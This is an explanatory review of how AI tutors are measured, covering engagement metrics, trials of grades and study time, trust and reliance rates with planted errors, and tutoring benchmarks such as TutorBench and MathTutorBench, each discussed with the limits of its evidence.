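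Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy used these metrics in about 20 product tests covering more than 15 million tutoring threads. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised next-problem success by 3.4%. Giving it the log of the student's conversation at first brought no measurable improvement in performance. After the developers converted the log to plain text and extended it to cover the previous 24 hours, cognitive engagement rose by 5.09%. Khan Academy reported no gain in next-problem success for the revised version. Students may well have been thinking more, but cognitive engagement is the easier of the two measures to improve.

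Khan Academy also watches for side effects, such as more mathematical errors or more answers given away before the student has tried, because a change can improve one measure while worsening another. Sometimes the measures improve together. In one test, the developers limited the system's mathematics check to the steps the student had already done. Replies came 0.4 seconds faster, and Khanmigo gave away the answer half as often.

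### What students do with feedback

A message shows how a student responds to the tutor, and the student's next piece of work shows whether the tutor's reply was any use. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's code failed a test, an AI tutor wrote feedback, and the student could submit again as often as needed. A language model then compared each submission with the next one and judged which sentences of the feedback the student had acted on. This gives two scores:

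relevance = sentences acted on / all sentences in the feedback

success = sentences applied correctly / sentences acted on

If a student acts on three of four sentences and applies two correctly, relevance is 75% and success is 67%.

The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the 2025 tutor began by looking for likely misconceptions on a list that instructors had written. Students acted on 64% to 74% of the 2024 tutor's feedback, depending on the assignment, and 81% to 86% of the 2025 tutor's. Ratings of the feedback were much closer. For example, the 2024 tutor recognised the student's mistake in 94% of replies and the 2025 tutor in 98%. The 2025 tutor's success scores were clearly better on the first two assignments, no better on two others and slightly worse on one. Different students took the course each year, so the change of tutor may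 not explain all of these differences.

Average success was higher after the few replies in which a tutor gave away the answer. With the first tutor, it was 68% after those replies and 51% after the others. With the second, it was 79% and 53%, although at most about 25 of its replies gave the answer away. Niousha and colleagues attribute the higher scores to copying. A tutor that gave away every answer would probably score very well on success, so they recommend reading the score alongside a rating of the feedback.

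They also conclude that engagement scores are more strongly associated with students' ratings of helpfulness than feedback quality is. The evidence for this is thin. On a standard measure of fit, engagement scores account for 0.47% of the variation in ratings and quality scores for 0.48%, so neither predicts much. The study did not test learning, and it can't always separate the tutor's influence from that of the automatic tests, which showed students what had failed.

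### Study that a tutor displaces

These measures cover what students do inside a tutor, but a tutor can also change what they do in the rest of a course. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who also studied Goblins, led a trial there in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which instructors would add a GPT-4o assistant to their course websites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The assistant drew on materials each instructor had selected.

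Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. They were also active on the course website on fewer days (0.51 SD lower), and their recorded participation (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with access, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

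Some of the drop in activity could be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for a deadline doesn't need to look up the page. Missed quizzes and assignments are harder to explain that way. In a survey, students who used the assistant were also more likely than classmates who didn't use it to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

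In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), education professor Brendan Bartanen argues that students' use of the assistant cannot explain effects this large. He points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with it in tutoring mode, in which it guides students instead of answering directly. If the whole 0.29 SD loss fell on the 15% who used it, they would have lost about 1.9 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile. That is not believable for a tool that many of them tried once.

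The assistant may have affected students who never opened it. The blog post *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026) reports that non-users' grades also fell, and suggests that the assistant's presence made AI seem more acceptable in the course. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT. Differences between instructors seem at least as likely to explain the drop. Instructors grade differently and set different amounts of online work, and with only 30 of them, one group could easily have had more strict graders by chance. The survey is reasonable evidence that some students replaced contact with their instructors, but the trial is weak evidence that this lowered their grades.

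A larger university trial found the opposite effect on learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors and simulated people for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and compared how each class's results changed from earlier years. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Measured engagement changed by −0.07 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

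Engagement in that trial meant whatever each course recorded, such as attendance, completed homework or time on the course website. Most study outside class went unrecorded, so students may have worked harder than the data show. About a quarter of the instructors noticed changes in how students sought human help, and one reported fewer emails and office visits. Fewer questions to instructors accompanied lower grades at Maryland, but they also occurred in at least one class of a programme that raised exam scores. A drop in contact could therefore mean that students are missing out on help or that they are getting it elsewhere.

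### Time on task when students can paste answers

Time spent on a problem used to be a rough but fair sign of effort. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics practice platform, to test whether chatbots have changed that. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. ALEKS itself added no generative AI, so any change would have to come from outside the platform.

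For each age group, they estimated how the gap between the two kinds of problem changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (1 if word problem, 0 if not) × quarters since release

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affect every problem. For college students, β was −0.0284, so time on word problems fell by about 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, this compounds to a fall of about 27% (e^(11 × −0.0284) − 1). The fall was 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, with no detectable change for fifth-graders, who presumably have less freedom to use chatbots.

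To check whether students had become quicker by learning better methods, the researchers looked at a college placement test on the same platform. Without supervision, students' time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Under supervision, the gap did not change, as one would expect if the speed came from using a chatbot.

The researchers also looked at test questions that check whether students have retained earlier material. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%. Judging by the unsupervised scores, students seemed to be improving at word problems, even though supervised students were getting worse at them.

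The evidence on retention is weaker than the evidence on time. It comes from 6,698 supervised answers, and the interval for the fall in the odds of a correct answer runs from 2% to 44%. The study times and the test answers came from different groups of students, and nobody observed any of them using AI. Still, it is hard to explain why scores would fall under supervision and rise without it unless students were using AI.

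An adaptive tutor normally treats a quick, correct answer as mastery and moves the student on. If the student pasted the problem into a chatbot, the tutor then sets harder work even though the student hasn't learned the skill. Time spent is also hard to interpret when researchers compare it in a trial, because fewer minutes can mean that students learned faster or that they skipped the work. Even when the minutes are equal, some may have been spent waiting for a chatbot in another tab.

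### When more engagement means more learning

A tutor needs some minimum amount of use to teach anything, as the reading trials showed. Above that minimum, extra engagement helps if the student spends it on the difficult part. In the Taipei Python course, Chung and colleagues attributed nearly all the gain from adaptive practice to more time and more attempts. FutureEd gives a similar explanation for NUMI, where a student without the AI could skim a worked solution and move on, while the AI tutor went through the mistake step by step.

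The best way to check whether a measure of engagement matters is to raise it and then test the students. Robinson's helpers added a few minutes a week, and reading scores did not improve, though total time was probably still too low to matter. NUMI's mastery rule got students to answer many more questions, with no detectable benefit a week later. In a university marketing course, *Interact More, Learn More?* found no difference in performance between students with and without an AI tutor, and how often students used the tutor did not affect their results.

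Students can also generate a lot of logged activity with very little thought. Nearly a quarter of the messages in the Khanmigo trial were clicks on suggested prompts. If a student clicks through every hint until the answer is obvious, the log will show both high activity and a solved problem.

Companies can increase use of an AI tutor without improving its teaching, because students will usually reply if it asks another question. The most common reason human tutors on Eedi edited LearnLM's drafts was that it kept asking questions after students had run out of patience. A company that chose between versions by messages per student might have preferred the unedited drafts. That measure would also count a student who understood after one exchange as less engaged than one who was still confused after ten.

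## How trust in an AI tutor is measured

Trust is a student's belief that an AI tutor will be right or helpful, while reliance is following its advice. A student may trust a tutor in general but reject a reply that looks odd, or doubt the tutor but copy its answer because homework is due soon. A log can show that a student asked for help, but not whether the student believed the reply.

### Why the highest trust score is not the best one

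Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper on trust in automation, which defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) builds on that definition and stresses that reliance is behaviour, so an observer can see it directly. Trust usually increases reliance, but people also follow advice they do not trust when they have nothing better.

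Lee and See argued that trust should match what a system can do, which researchers call calibrated trust. People who trust a system too much misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while people who trust it too little leave a good system unused.

Suppose a tutor is right 95% of the time on equations and 60% on geometry diagrams. A student who trusts it completely will learn false things about diagrams, and one who distrusts it completely will miss good help with equations. A student with calibrated trust believes it on equations and checks what it says about diagrams. If a company made the tutor sound more confident without making it more accurate, trust scores would probably rise and students would be worse off.

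AI tutors make mistakes that a trusting student would act on. Jacobs and colleagues tried a Gemini tutor with children learning Scratch. It missed most of the children's mistakes, and in 48 of its 1,170 replies it pointed out a mistake that did not exist, so a child who trusted it fully would have changed correct work.

### Asking students how much they trust a tutor

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which dates from 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Their trust score is the average rating, with ratings of the negative statements reversed.

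*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tests whether the scale works for modern AI. In each of two studies, 270 people in the United States read a description of an AI product, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the description said the product performed well than when it said the product performed badly. A statistical model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the product. In two further studies, a version of the scale cut to three statements predicted intentions much as the full one did. A tutor could plausibly ask students to rate three statements after every session, but rating all twelve would annoy them and interrupt their work.

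The people in the first two studies read about products without using them, and they stated their intentions just after rating their trust. Actions are harder to predict than intentions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who used the evidence behind the advice more tended to report relying on the system less.

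Newer questionnaires target students. *The critical role of trust in adopting AI-powered educational technology for learning* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures how students perceive educational AI, because trust affects whether they are willing to adopt it. *Trust in AI* (2026) describes a scale for online distance learners. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* presents one for children, since most trust scales use language and reasoning meant for adults.

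Such questionnaires can help a school predict whether students will accept a tutor, but they don't measure whether the tutor is good enough to justify students' trust. A rating of 6 out of 7 may be right for a good tutor and far too high for a poor one.

Averaging the answers can also make a student with strong mixed feelings look the same as one with no strong feelings. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue that trust and distrust are separate attitudes and that researchers should consider measuring both. One student might give both the trusting and the suspicious statements a 6, perhaps because the tutor is excellent at algebra and unreliable with diagrams. Another, with no strong feelings, might give every statement a 4. If both halves of the scale count equally, both students get a trust score of 4.

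Students' ratings of their own AI knowledge have not been shown to be a good substitute for a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's self-ratings with their test scores and found a correlation of 0.055, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three studies came from one research programme, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The paper also describes a study of 800 adults in Israel in which people who knew more about how to evaluate AI's claims tended to trust generative AI less.

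### Two rates for right and wrong advice

In a behavioural test, researchers give students advice they know to be right or wrong and record what the students do with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. They found 22 experiments, seven of them in education, but no agreed way to calculate the result. They concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

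The simplest approach uses two rates:

acceptance of right advice = right answers the student accepts / right answers the tutor gives

rejection of wrong advice = wrong answers the student rejects / wrong answers the tutor gives

Three hypothetical students use a tutor that gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. The first accepts every answer. The second checks the answers, accepting 85 of the right ones and rejecting 8 of the wrong ones. The third accepts nine in ten without reading them.

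| Student | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Answers accepted in total | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 100 | 90 |
| Checks | 85 of 90 (94%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 87 | 93 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 81 of 90 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 90 | 82 |

The random student is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, but looks perfectly calibrated because they accept 90% of the answers from a tutor that is right 90% of the time. The student who checks accepts 94% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and this 74-point gap is the evidence of judgement. The gap is zero for the other two students.

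Counting correct decisions is less informative, because the student who never checks makes 90 and the student who checks makes 93. The total also depends on how often the tutor is wrong. If half its answers were wrong, the student who never checks would make 50 correct decisions while behaving the same way.

Ten wrong answers are too few to measure accurately how often one student rejects them. The student who rejected eight could plausibly have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 50% to 94%. Wrong answers are also harder to collect when the tutor is more accurate. At the error rate of LearnLM's drafts in the Eedi trial, a student would have to read more than 7,000 messages to see ten errors, so researchers often plant errors.

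### What the student would have answered alone

A student who accepts a right answer may have known it already, and in that case the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people to answer first, showing them the advice, and then letting them revise. They count only the cases in which the advice could have made a difference:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

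relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Of the 90 questions the tutor got right, suppose the student who checks would have got 70 right without help. The student accepted the tutor's answers to all 70 and to 15 of the other 20, so relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, compared with 94% on the simple rate. Of the ten questions the tutor got wrong, suppose the student had five right at first and kept four of those answers. Relative self-reliance is then 80%. The other four rejections don't count, because the student's own answers were also wrong.

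Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong on half of the reviews. People who saw the advice alone switched to it 29.6% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9% of the time. The researchers interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they were mostly sticking to their first answer.

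Other participants also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they were a little better at telling the two apart. Their average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for people who saw no explanation, so the questionnaire alone would have shown no effect.

Explanations do not reliably help people catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This matters for tutoring because most of what a tutor writes is explanation.

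Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone. This standard is sensible for a doctor reading scans but poor for a student. In the example above, the student who checks the tutor's answers gets 89 right, 85 accepted from the tutor and four kept against its advice. The student who copies everything does better with the tutor's help, getting 90 right, but has practised nothing and accepted ten wrong answers.

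### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a chatbot for people learning introductory statistics. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). They worked through practice problems on a site like an online course platform, where they could ask the chatbot anything, read an online textbook and search the web. Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for using it well.

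On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' confidence in their own abilities.

The 15% probably overstates how many errors students notice in ordinary use, where nobody pays them to look. Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, which would bias the figure downward. The figure should be reported with the share of correct replies that learners reported as wrong, because a learner who reported every reply would catch every error. The loss on practice problems is large because Li and colleagues placed each error in the topic the learner was studying. A tutor that rarely errs would do much less damage overall.

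When participants encountered errors, practice accuracy fell more for women and for those who knew less statistics. People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report the errors. These results don't show that every one of these groups did worse on both measures.

Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, found a similar pattern with 50 undergraduates who solved 14 Python problems. An AI assistant made a recommendation for each problem, six of which contained deliberate errors. Students who trusted the assistant more afterwards tended to have followed more of the wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.441).

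The researchers suggest that trust makes students check less, and that each error they miss then increases their trust. The correlation fits another explanation equally well. Students who do not notice the errors think the assistant was right all 14 times, so they have good reason to trust it. Students' general trust in AI before the task did not predict how many wrong recommendations they followed, which slightly favours the second explanation.

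### Judging an answer takes knowledge that learners lack

Doctors who receive advice from an AI system already know medicine, but students have to judge a tutor's answers while they are still learning the subject. In the study by Pitts and colleagues, students who rated their programming knowledge higher made more correct decisions overall about the AI's recommendations (a correlation of 0.370) and were less likely to reject good ones (−0.439). Self-rated knowledge had no significant correlation with following bad recommendations.

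Some learners in Li's study checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. The first approach works for someone who knows the subject, but a student who thinks 1/4 + 2/3 is 3/7 will check a tutor that says 11/12 and accept one that says 3/7. Students who check this way are least likely to catch the errors that match their misconceptions, and those errors also do the most to entrench the misconceptions.

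Accepting every answer can even be the best policy for a beginner who only wants correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who can't tell good advice from bad do best to follow all of it whenever the adviser is right more often than they are. Suppose a student would get 40 of 100 answers right alone and the tutor gets 90 right. If the student can't spot the tutor's errors, accepting everything gives 90 correct answers. Telling this student to be more sceptical will not help unless the student also gets a way to check the answers.

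Checking an answer sometimes takes less knowledge than working it out. A student who cannot add fractions may still notice that 3/7 is too small to be the sum of 1/2 and 2/5, because it is less than 1/2. A tutor could teach such checks, and a trust measure could then test whether students use them.

The self-reliance rate also can't always be calculated for beginners. It counts only cases in which the student was right before seeing wrong advice, and a student who would have got all ten of those questions wrong has no such cases. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) add in *Do Students Rely on AI?* that learners often have no first answer, because they ask the AI how to begin.

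### Following ChatGPT in a real quiz

Zheng and colleagues measured trust from students' conversations with a chatbot, without requiring students to give their own answer first. In autumn 2023, students in university science, mathematics and economics courses could consult GPT-4 during a short quiz. For each of 315 conversations with 182 students, a language model judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, whether it addressed the question, and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants marked the students' final answers.

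The chatbot gave correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations, and students followed it in 131 (62%). It gave wrong advice in 56 conversations, and students followed it in 30 (54%). With so few cases of wrong advice, this difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that students could tell good advice from bad.

The researchers reached a more favourable conclusion, that students did not over-rely on the chatbot. They compared 46 conversations in which students ignored good advice and got the question wrong with 13 in which students followed bad advice and got it wrong. But the chatbot gave good advice nearly four times as often as bad, so the two failure rates were almost equal, at 22% of conversations with good advice and 23% of those with bad advice.

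Students who followed good advice reached a correct answer in only 65 of those 131 conversations. In two of the 131, the chatbot correctly told a student that a change in entropy is heat divided by temperature, and the student accepted this. One student mistakenly divided by 20, the temperature in degrees Celsius. The other divided by 293, the same temperature in kelvin, which the formula requires.

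Students still got the question right in 17 of the 30 conversations in which they followed wrong advice. They may have used a sound part of the advice, or the language model may have misjudged some of the chatbot's answers, since its labels matched human experts' labels a little over 85% of the time. That is another reason to be cautious about the small gap. The students were also new to ChatGPT, and GPT-4 made more mistakes than current models do.

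### Warnings, disclaimers and shorter replies

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a stronger version in a Canadian university course on databases (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). The 199 students answered a hard question alone and then revised their answer with a GPT-4 tutor. For half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check what it had said.

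The tutor often explained the question badly, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers. Their confidence in those answers still rose by 0.94 on a seven-point scale. Low trust did not protect them, as their average agreement at the start with a statement that they trusted chatbots to be accurate was only 3.15 out of 7. Of the students who saw the reminders, 42% left their answer unchanged, compared with 36% of the others. Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers may reduce reliance on wrong advice. Making fewer changes was better here, but with a good tutor it would have lost students marks.

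Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, followed up their planted-error study by changing how the chatbot wrote. Learners were better at detecting logical errors when its replies were shorter, perhaps because they had less text to search for the bad step, but they did not consult other sources more.

A version that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed, probably because a warning on every reply doesn't help students identify the wrong ones. If the tutor in the earlier example hedged all 100 answers, 90 of the warnings would be about correct ones. Students can check everything, which takes time, or trust everything a little less, which leads them to reject more wrong advice but also some right advice. To help students tell the two apart, a tutor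 would have to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied the effect of a warning by itself in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. In autumn 2025, 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practised equations with a cartoon fox that gave hints. Randomly chosen pupils read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should read its messages carefully. The hints contained no errors and came from fixed rules written by the researchers, not from a language model.

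Pupils who got the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken. It is odd that pupils asked for more hints after reading that the source was unreliable, but they may have wanted a second hint to check the first, or the warning may have made them less sure of their own work. Because the fox made no mistakes, the experiment could not show whether the warning helped pupils catch them. Many pupils also missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the effect on learning is unknown.

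### Relying on a tutor without trusting it

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether students rely on tutors because they trust them, and therefore whether calibrating trust would fix reliance. It draws on long interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering problems. Some explanations came from people and some from AI, and the labels were sometimes hidden or swapped.

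The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but went to them less often, because they feared looking incompetent. They expected AI to make mistakes but used it anyway. One explained, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Another said AI was the only option at two in the morning.

Interviews with eight people can show that trust and reliance sometimes differ, but not how often. The researchers also depended on students' own accounts of their habits, and using a tutor is not the same as following its advice. A student who consults an AI every night and checks each answer relies on it heavily for access to help but only moderately for correct answers, and that reliance may be quite well calibrated. Still, the interviews give reason to doubt that a more accurate trust score would change behaviour much, because students opened the chatbot out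 of convenience and embarrassment.

### What a good measure would need

To measure trust in a tutor, researchers need replies they know to be right or wrong, so that they can calculate how often students accept each kind. The wrong replies should resemble errors that tutors really make, including approving a student's mistake, which is harder to spot than a wrong sum. Each student sees only a few errors, but researchers can pool responses from many students. If 100 students each see 12 wrong replies, and each student's responses correlate at 0.2, the usual correction for clustering reduces the 1,200 observations to about 375 independent ones. That is enough to estimate a rejection rate of 40% to within about five percentage points.

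The test should also run over several sessions, because calibrated trust changes with experience. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 87 of the 182 students consulted ChatGPT on only one quiz question, so researchers can mostly learn only about those students' first impressions. A short trust rating before and after each session would show whether students who miss errors become more trusting, or whether trusting students miss more errors. Researchers could also make the tutor less reliable on one topic and see whether trust falls only there.

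Students then need a test without the tutor, because a student can reject a wrong answer without learning the right one. Comparing students who caught an error with those who missed it could be misleading, since those who caught it may have known more to begin with. A better design randomly gives half the students a wrong reply to a question and the other half a right one. The difference between the two groups' later scores on that question is the effect of the error.

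Tests that plant errors risk teaching students falsehoods, and Li's participants did much worse after meeting them. Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which students who studied and corrected wrong solutions understood the material more deeply than students who saw only correct ones. But those students knew that the solutions were wrong, and an error that a student never notices gives no such benefit.

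Several safeguards would reduce the harm. Researchers can tell students beforehand that some replies will contain errors, without saying which. The warning may make students more alert, so the test will probably overstate how many errors they catch in normal use. After each session, researchers can show students every planted error with its correction, then use a new question to check that they no longer believe the error. They can also avoid topics on the students' next exam and test adult volunteers before children.

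Researchers who promptly correct a tutor's errors cannot measure how long students go on believing them, because that would require leaving the students misinformed for weeks. Errors that tutors make in ordinary use could provide some of this evidence. Researchers could find these errors in the logs, test the students who saw them, and then give those students the correction.

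## How tutoring benchmarks score a model

A rubric benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tutoring situations and scores its replies against written criteria. Unlike a trial, it needs no students and no test for them to take alone. Because every model gets the same situations, developers can compare dozens of models. The scorer is usually an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's replies, because paying teachers to read every reply would be slow and expensive.

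### From a student's mistake to a score

Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, describe a benchmark built at the data company Scale AI. For each item, a subject expert wrote a question and a student's attempt or follow-up query. The expert also wrote an ideal tutor's reply and turned it into a list of pass/fail criteria. A critical criterion has a weight of 5 and an ordinary one a weight of 1. A serious failing, such as giving away the answer when the task was to give a hint, has a weight of −5. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score for the item is:

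score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a student adds 1/4 and 2/3 and gets 3/7, and the model is instructed to give a hint. Reply A is a full worked solution that also identifies the mistake. Reply B asks whether 3/7 is bigger or smaller than 2/3. Reply C says the student added the denominators and asks what number 4 and 3 both divide into. The criteria below are invented, but they follow TutorBench's format.

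| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the student added the denominators | 5 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Points to a common denominator | 5 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Leaves the next step to the student | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
| States the final answer | −5 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 5/11 (45%) | 1/11 (9%) | 11/11 (100%) |

Reply A scores five times as high as reply B, even after the penalty for giving away the answer. Reply B could still be the best of the three for a student who can find the mistake once they see that 3/7 is too small. The judge can't give credit for that because the item ends before the student responds.

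TutorBench has 1,490 items in six science, mathematics and computing subjects at high-school and Advanced Placement level. In each item, the model has to adapt an explanation to a student's follow-up question, assess a student's solution, or give a hint. In 828 items it also has to read an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. Each item has between 3 and 39 criteria, with 15,220 in total, and a model's final score is its average over the items.

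### What a TutorBench score means

The best model in the original paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.65%. On its *TutorBench* leaderboard, Scale Labs interprets this as failing nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria. That is true of these items, which the developers selected for difficulty. They tried every candidate item on five leading models and kept only those on which at least three scored below 50%. The low average is therefore partly a result of the selection, and the score doesn't estimate how often a model would fail an ordinary student.

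Muse Spark leads the current leaderboard with 68.55%. The next 13 models score between 52% and 57%, starting with GPT-5.4 Pro at 56.62%. Newer models have often done no better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 52.99%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 scores 53.49%, below the original GPT-5 (55.33%). The leaderboard includes no GPT-6 or Claude Fable model, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do.

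Muse Spark's 12-point lead far exceeds the margin of error of about one point. The lead could come from better tutoring or from fuller replies, since a reply that covers more will usually meet more criteria. Some of the lowest pass rates in the paper were for including examples or analogies (32.8%) and alternative solutions (41.9%). A model that added both to every reply might raise its score but overwhelm the student.

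Srinivasa and colleagues collected the replies of ChatGPT's study mode by hand from the website. Study mode scored 46.94%, more than eight points below GPT-5 without it. It often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question, and the judge marked the unfinished reply as it stood. In one item, a student misunderstood how temperature affects the fur colour of arctic foxes, and the criteria required the reply to steer the student towards other factors, such as daylight. GPT-5 did so at once. Study mode's short reply mentioned no other factor, though it might have done so two messages later.

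The format accounts for only part of the gap. Study mode also told one student that a faulty solution was solid, which is bad tutoring however long the reply is. The researchers kept study mode off the main ranking because they thought the comparison unfair. That seems right, since someone who saw only the two scores would conclude that OpenAI's tutoring instructions had made its model a worse tutor.

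### A scorer trained on teachers' replies

MathTutorBench relies less on written criteria. Macina and colleagues divided tutoring into seven tasks. In the first five, a model solves a problem, breaks a solution into guiding questions, decides whether a student's solution is correct, finds the first wrong step, and reaches the right answer after reading a wrong one. A computer can check the model's responses to these tasks against stored answers or reference questions. In the last two, the model writes the teacher's next message, first with a simple prompt and then with one that lists good teaching behaviours. The best message can't be determined from a stored answer, so the researchers trained a small model to score the messages.

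A model of this kind, called a reward model, reads a conversation and a reply and produces a single number. To train it, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same student and marked the better one, mostly by counting how many desirable features each had. Asking a guiding question counted in a reply's favour, and containing part of the solution counted against it. Training then reduces this quantity for each pair:

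loss = −log σ(score of better reply − score of worse reply − margin)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the margin, which can be zero, is larger when one reply is much better. With a margin of 1, scores of 3 for the better reply and 1 for the worse give a loss of 0.31, while equal scores give 1.31. The reward model therefore learns to score the better reply well above the worse one.

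The researchers tested the reward model on 482 real tutoring exchanges in which an expert teacher had rewritten a novice's reply. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose language models prompted to act as judges chose the expert's version less than 70% of the time, even with detailed teaching guidelines. Reward models trained on ordinary chat did little better than chance, which suggests that what people like in a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to what an expert teacher would write.

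The benchmark's main score is a win rate, the share of situations in which the reward model scores the AI's reply above a human teacher's. A 64% win rate doesn't mean that the AI teaches better than the teacher 64% of the time, because the reward model picks the wrong reply in about one in six expert–novice pairs and learned from features that a language model can produce on every turn.

Longer conversations were harder for most models. When the dialogue before the reply averaged about six messages instead of three, LLaMA3.1-70B's win rate fell from 63% to 49%, while LearnLM's stayed about the same, at 64% and 66%. Macina and colleagues suggest that simple questioning stops working after several rounds with a student.

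### How closely automatic scores match people's

The largest public test of automatic scoring was a 2025 competition with more than 50 teams, which Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*. The organisers took mathematics conversations in which a student had made a mistake and collected replies from seven language models and from human tutors. People then labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on four abilities:

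- whether the tutor recognised that there was a mistake
- whether the tutor showed where it was
- whether the tutor gave useful guidance without simply revealing the answer
- whether the student would know what to do next

In one example, a student says that 5 × 6 is 50. The tutor replies that 5 × 10 is 50, that 5 × 6 is something else, and asks the student to try again. The reply earned a "yes" for recognising the mistake.

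Teams had to build systems that predicted the human labels for 1,547 new replies. The organisers ranked teams by macro F1, which scores how well a system identifies each of the three labels and averages those scores equally. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because a system that always answers "yes" is right about 74% of the time on the first ability but has a macro F1 of only 28%.

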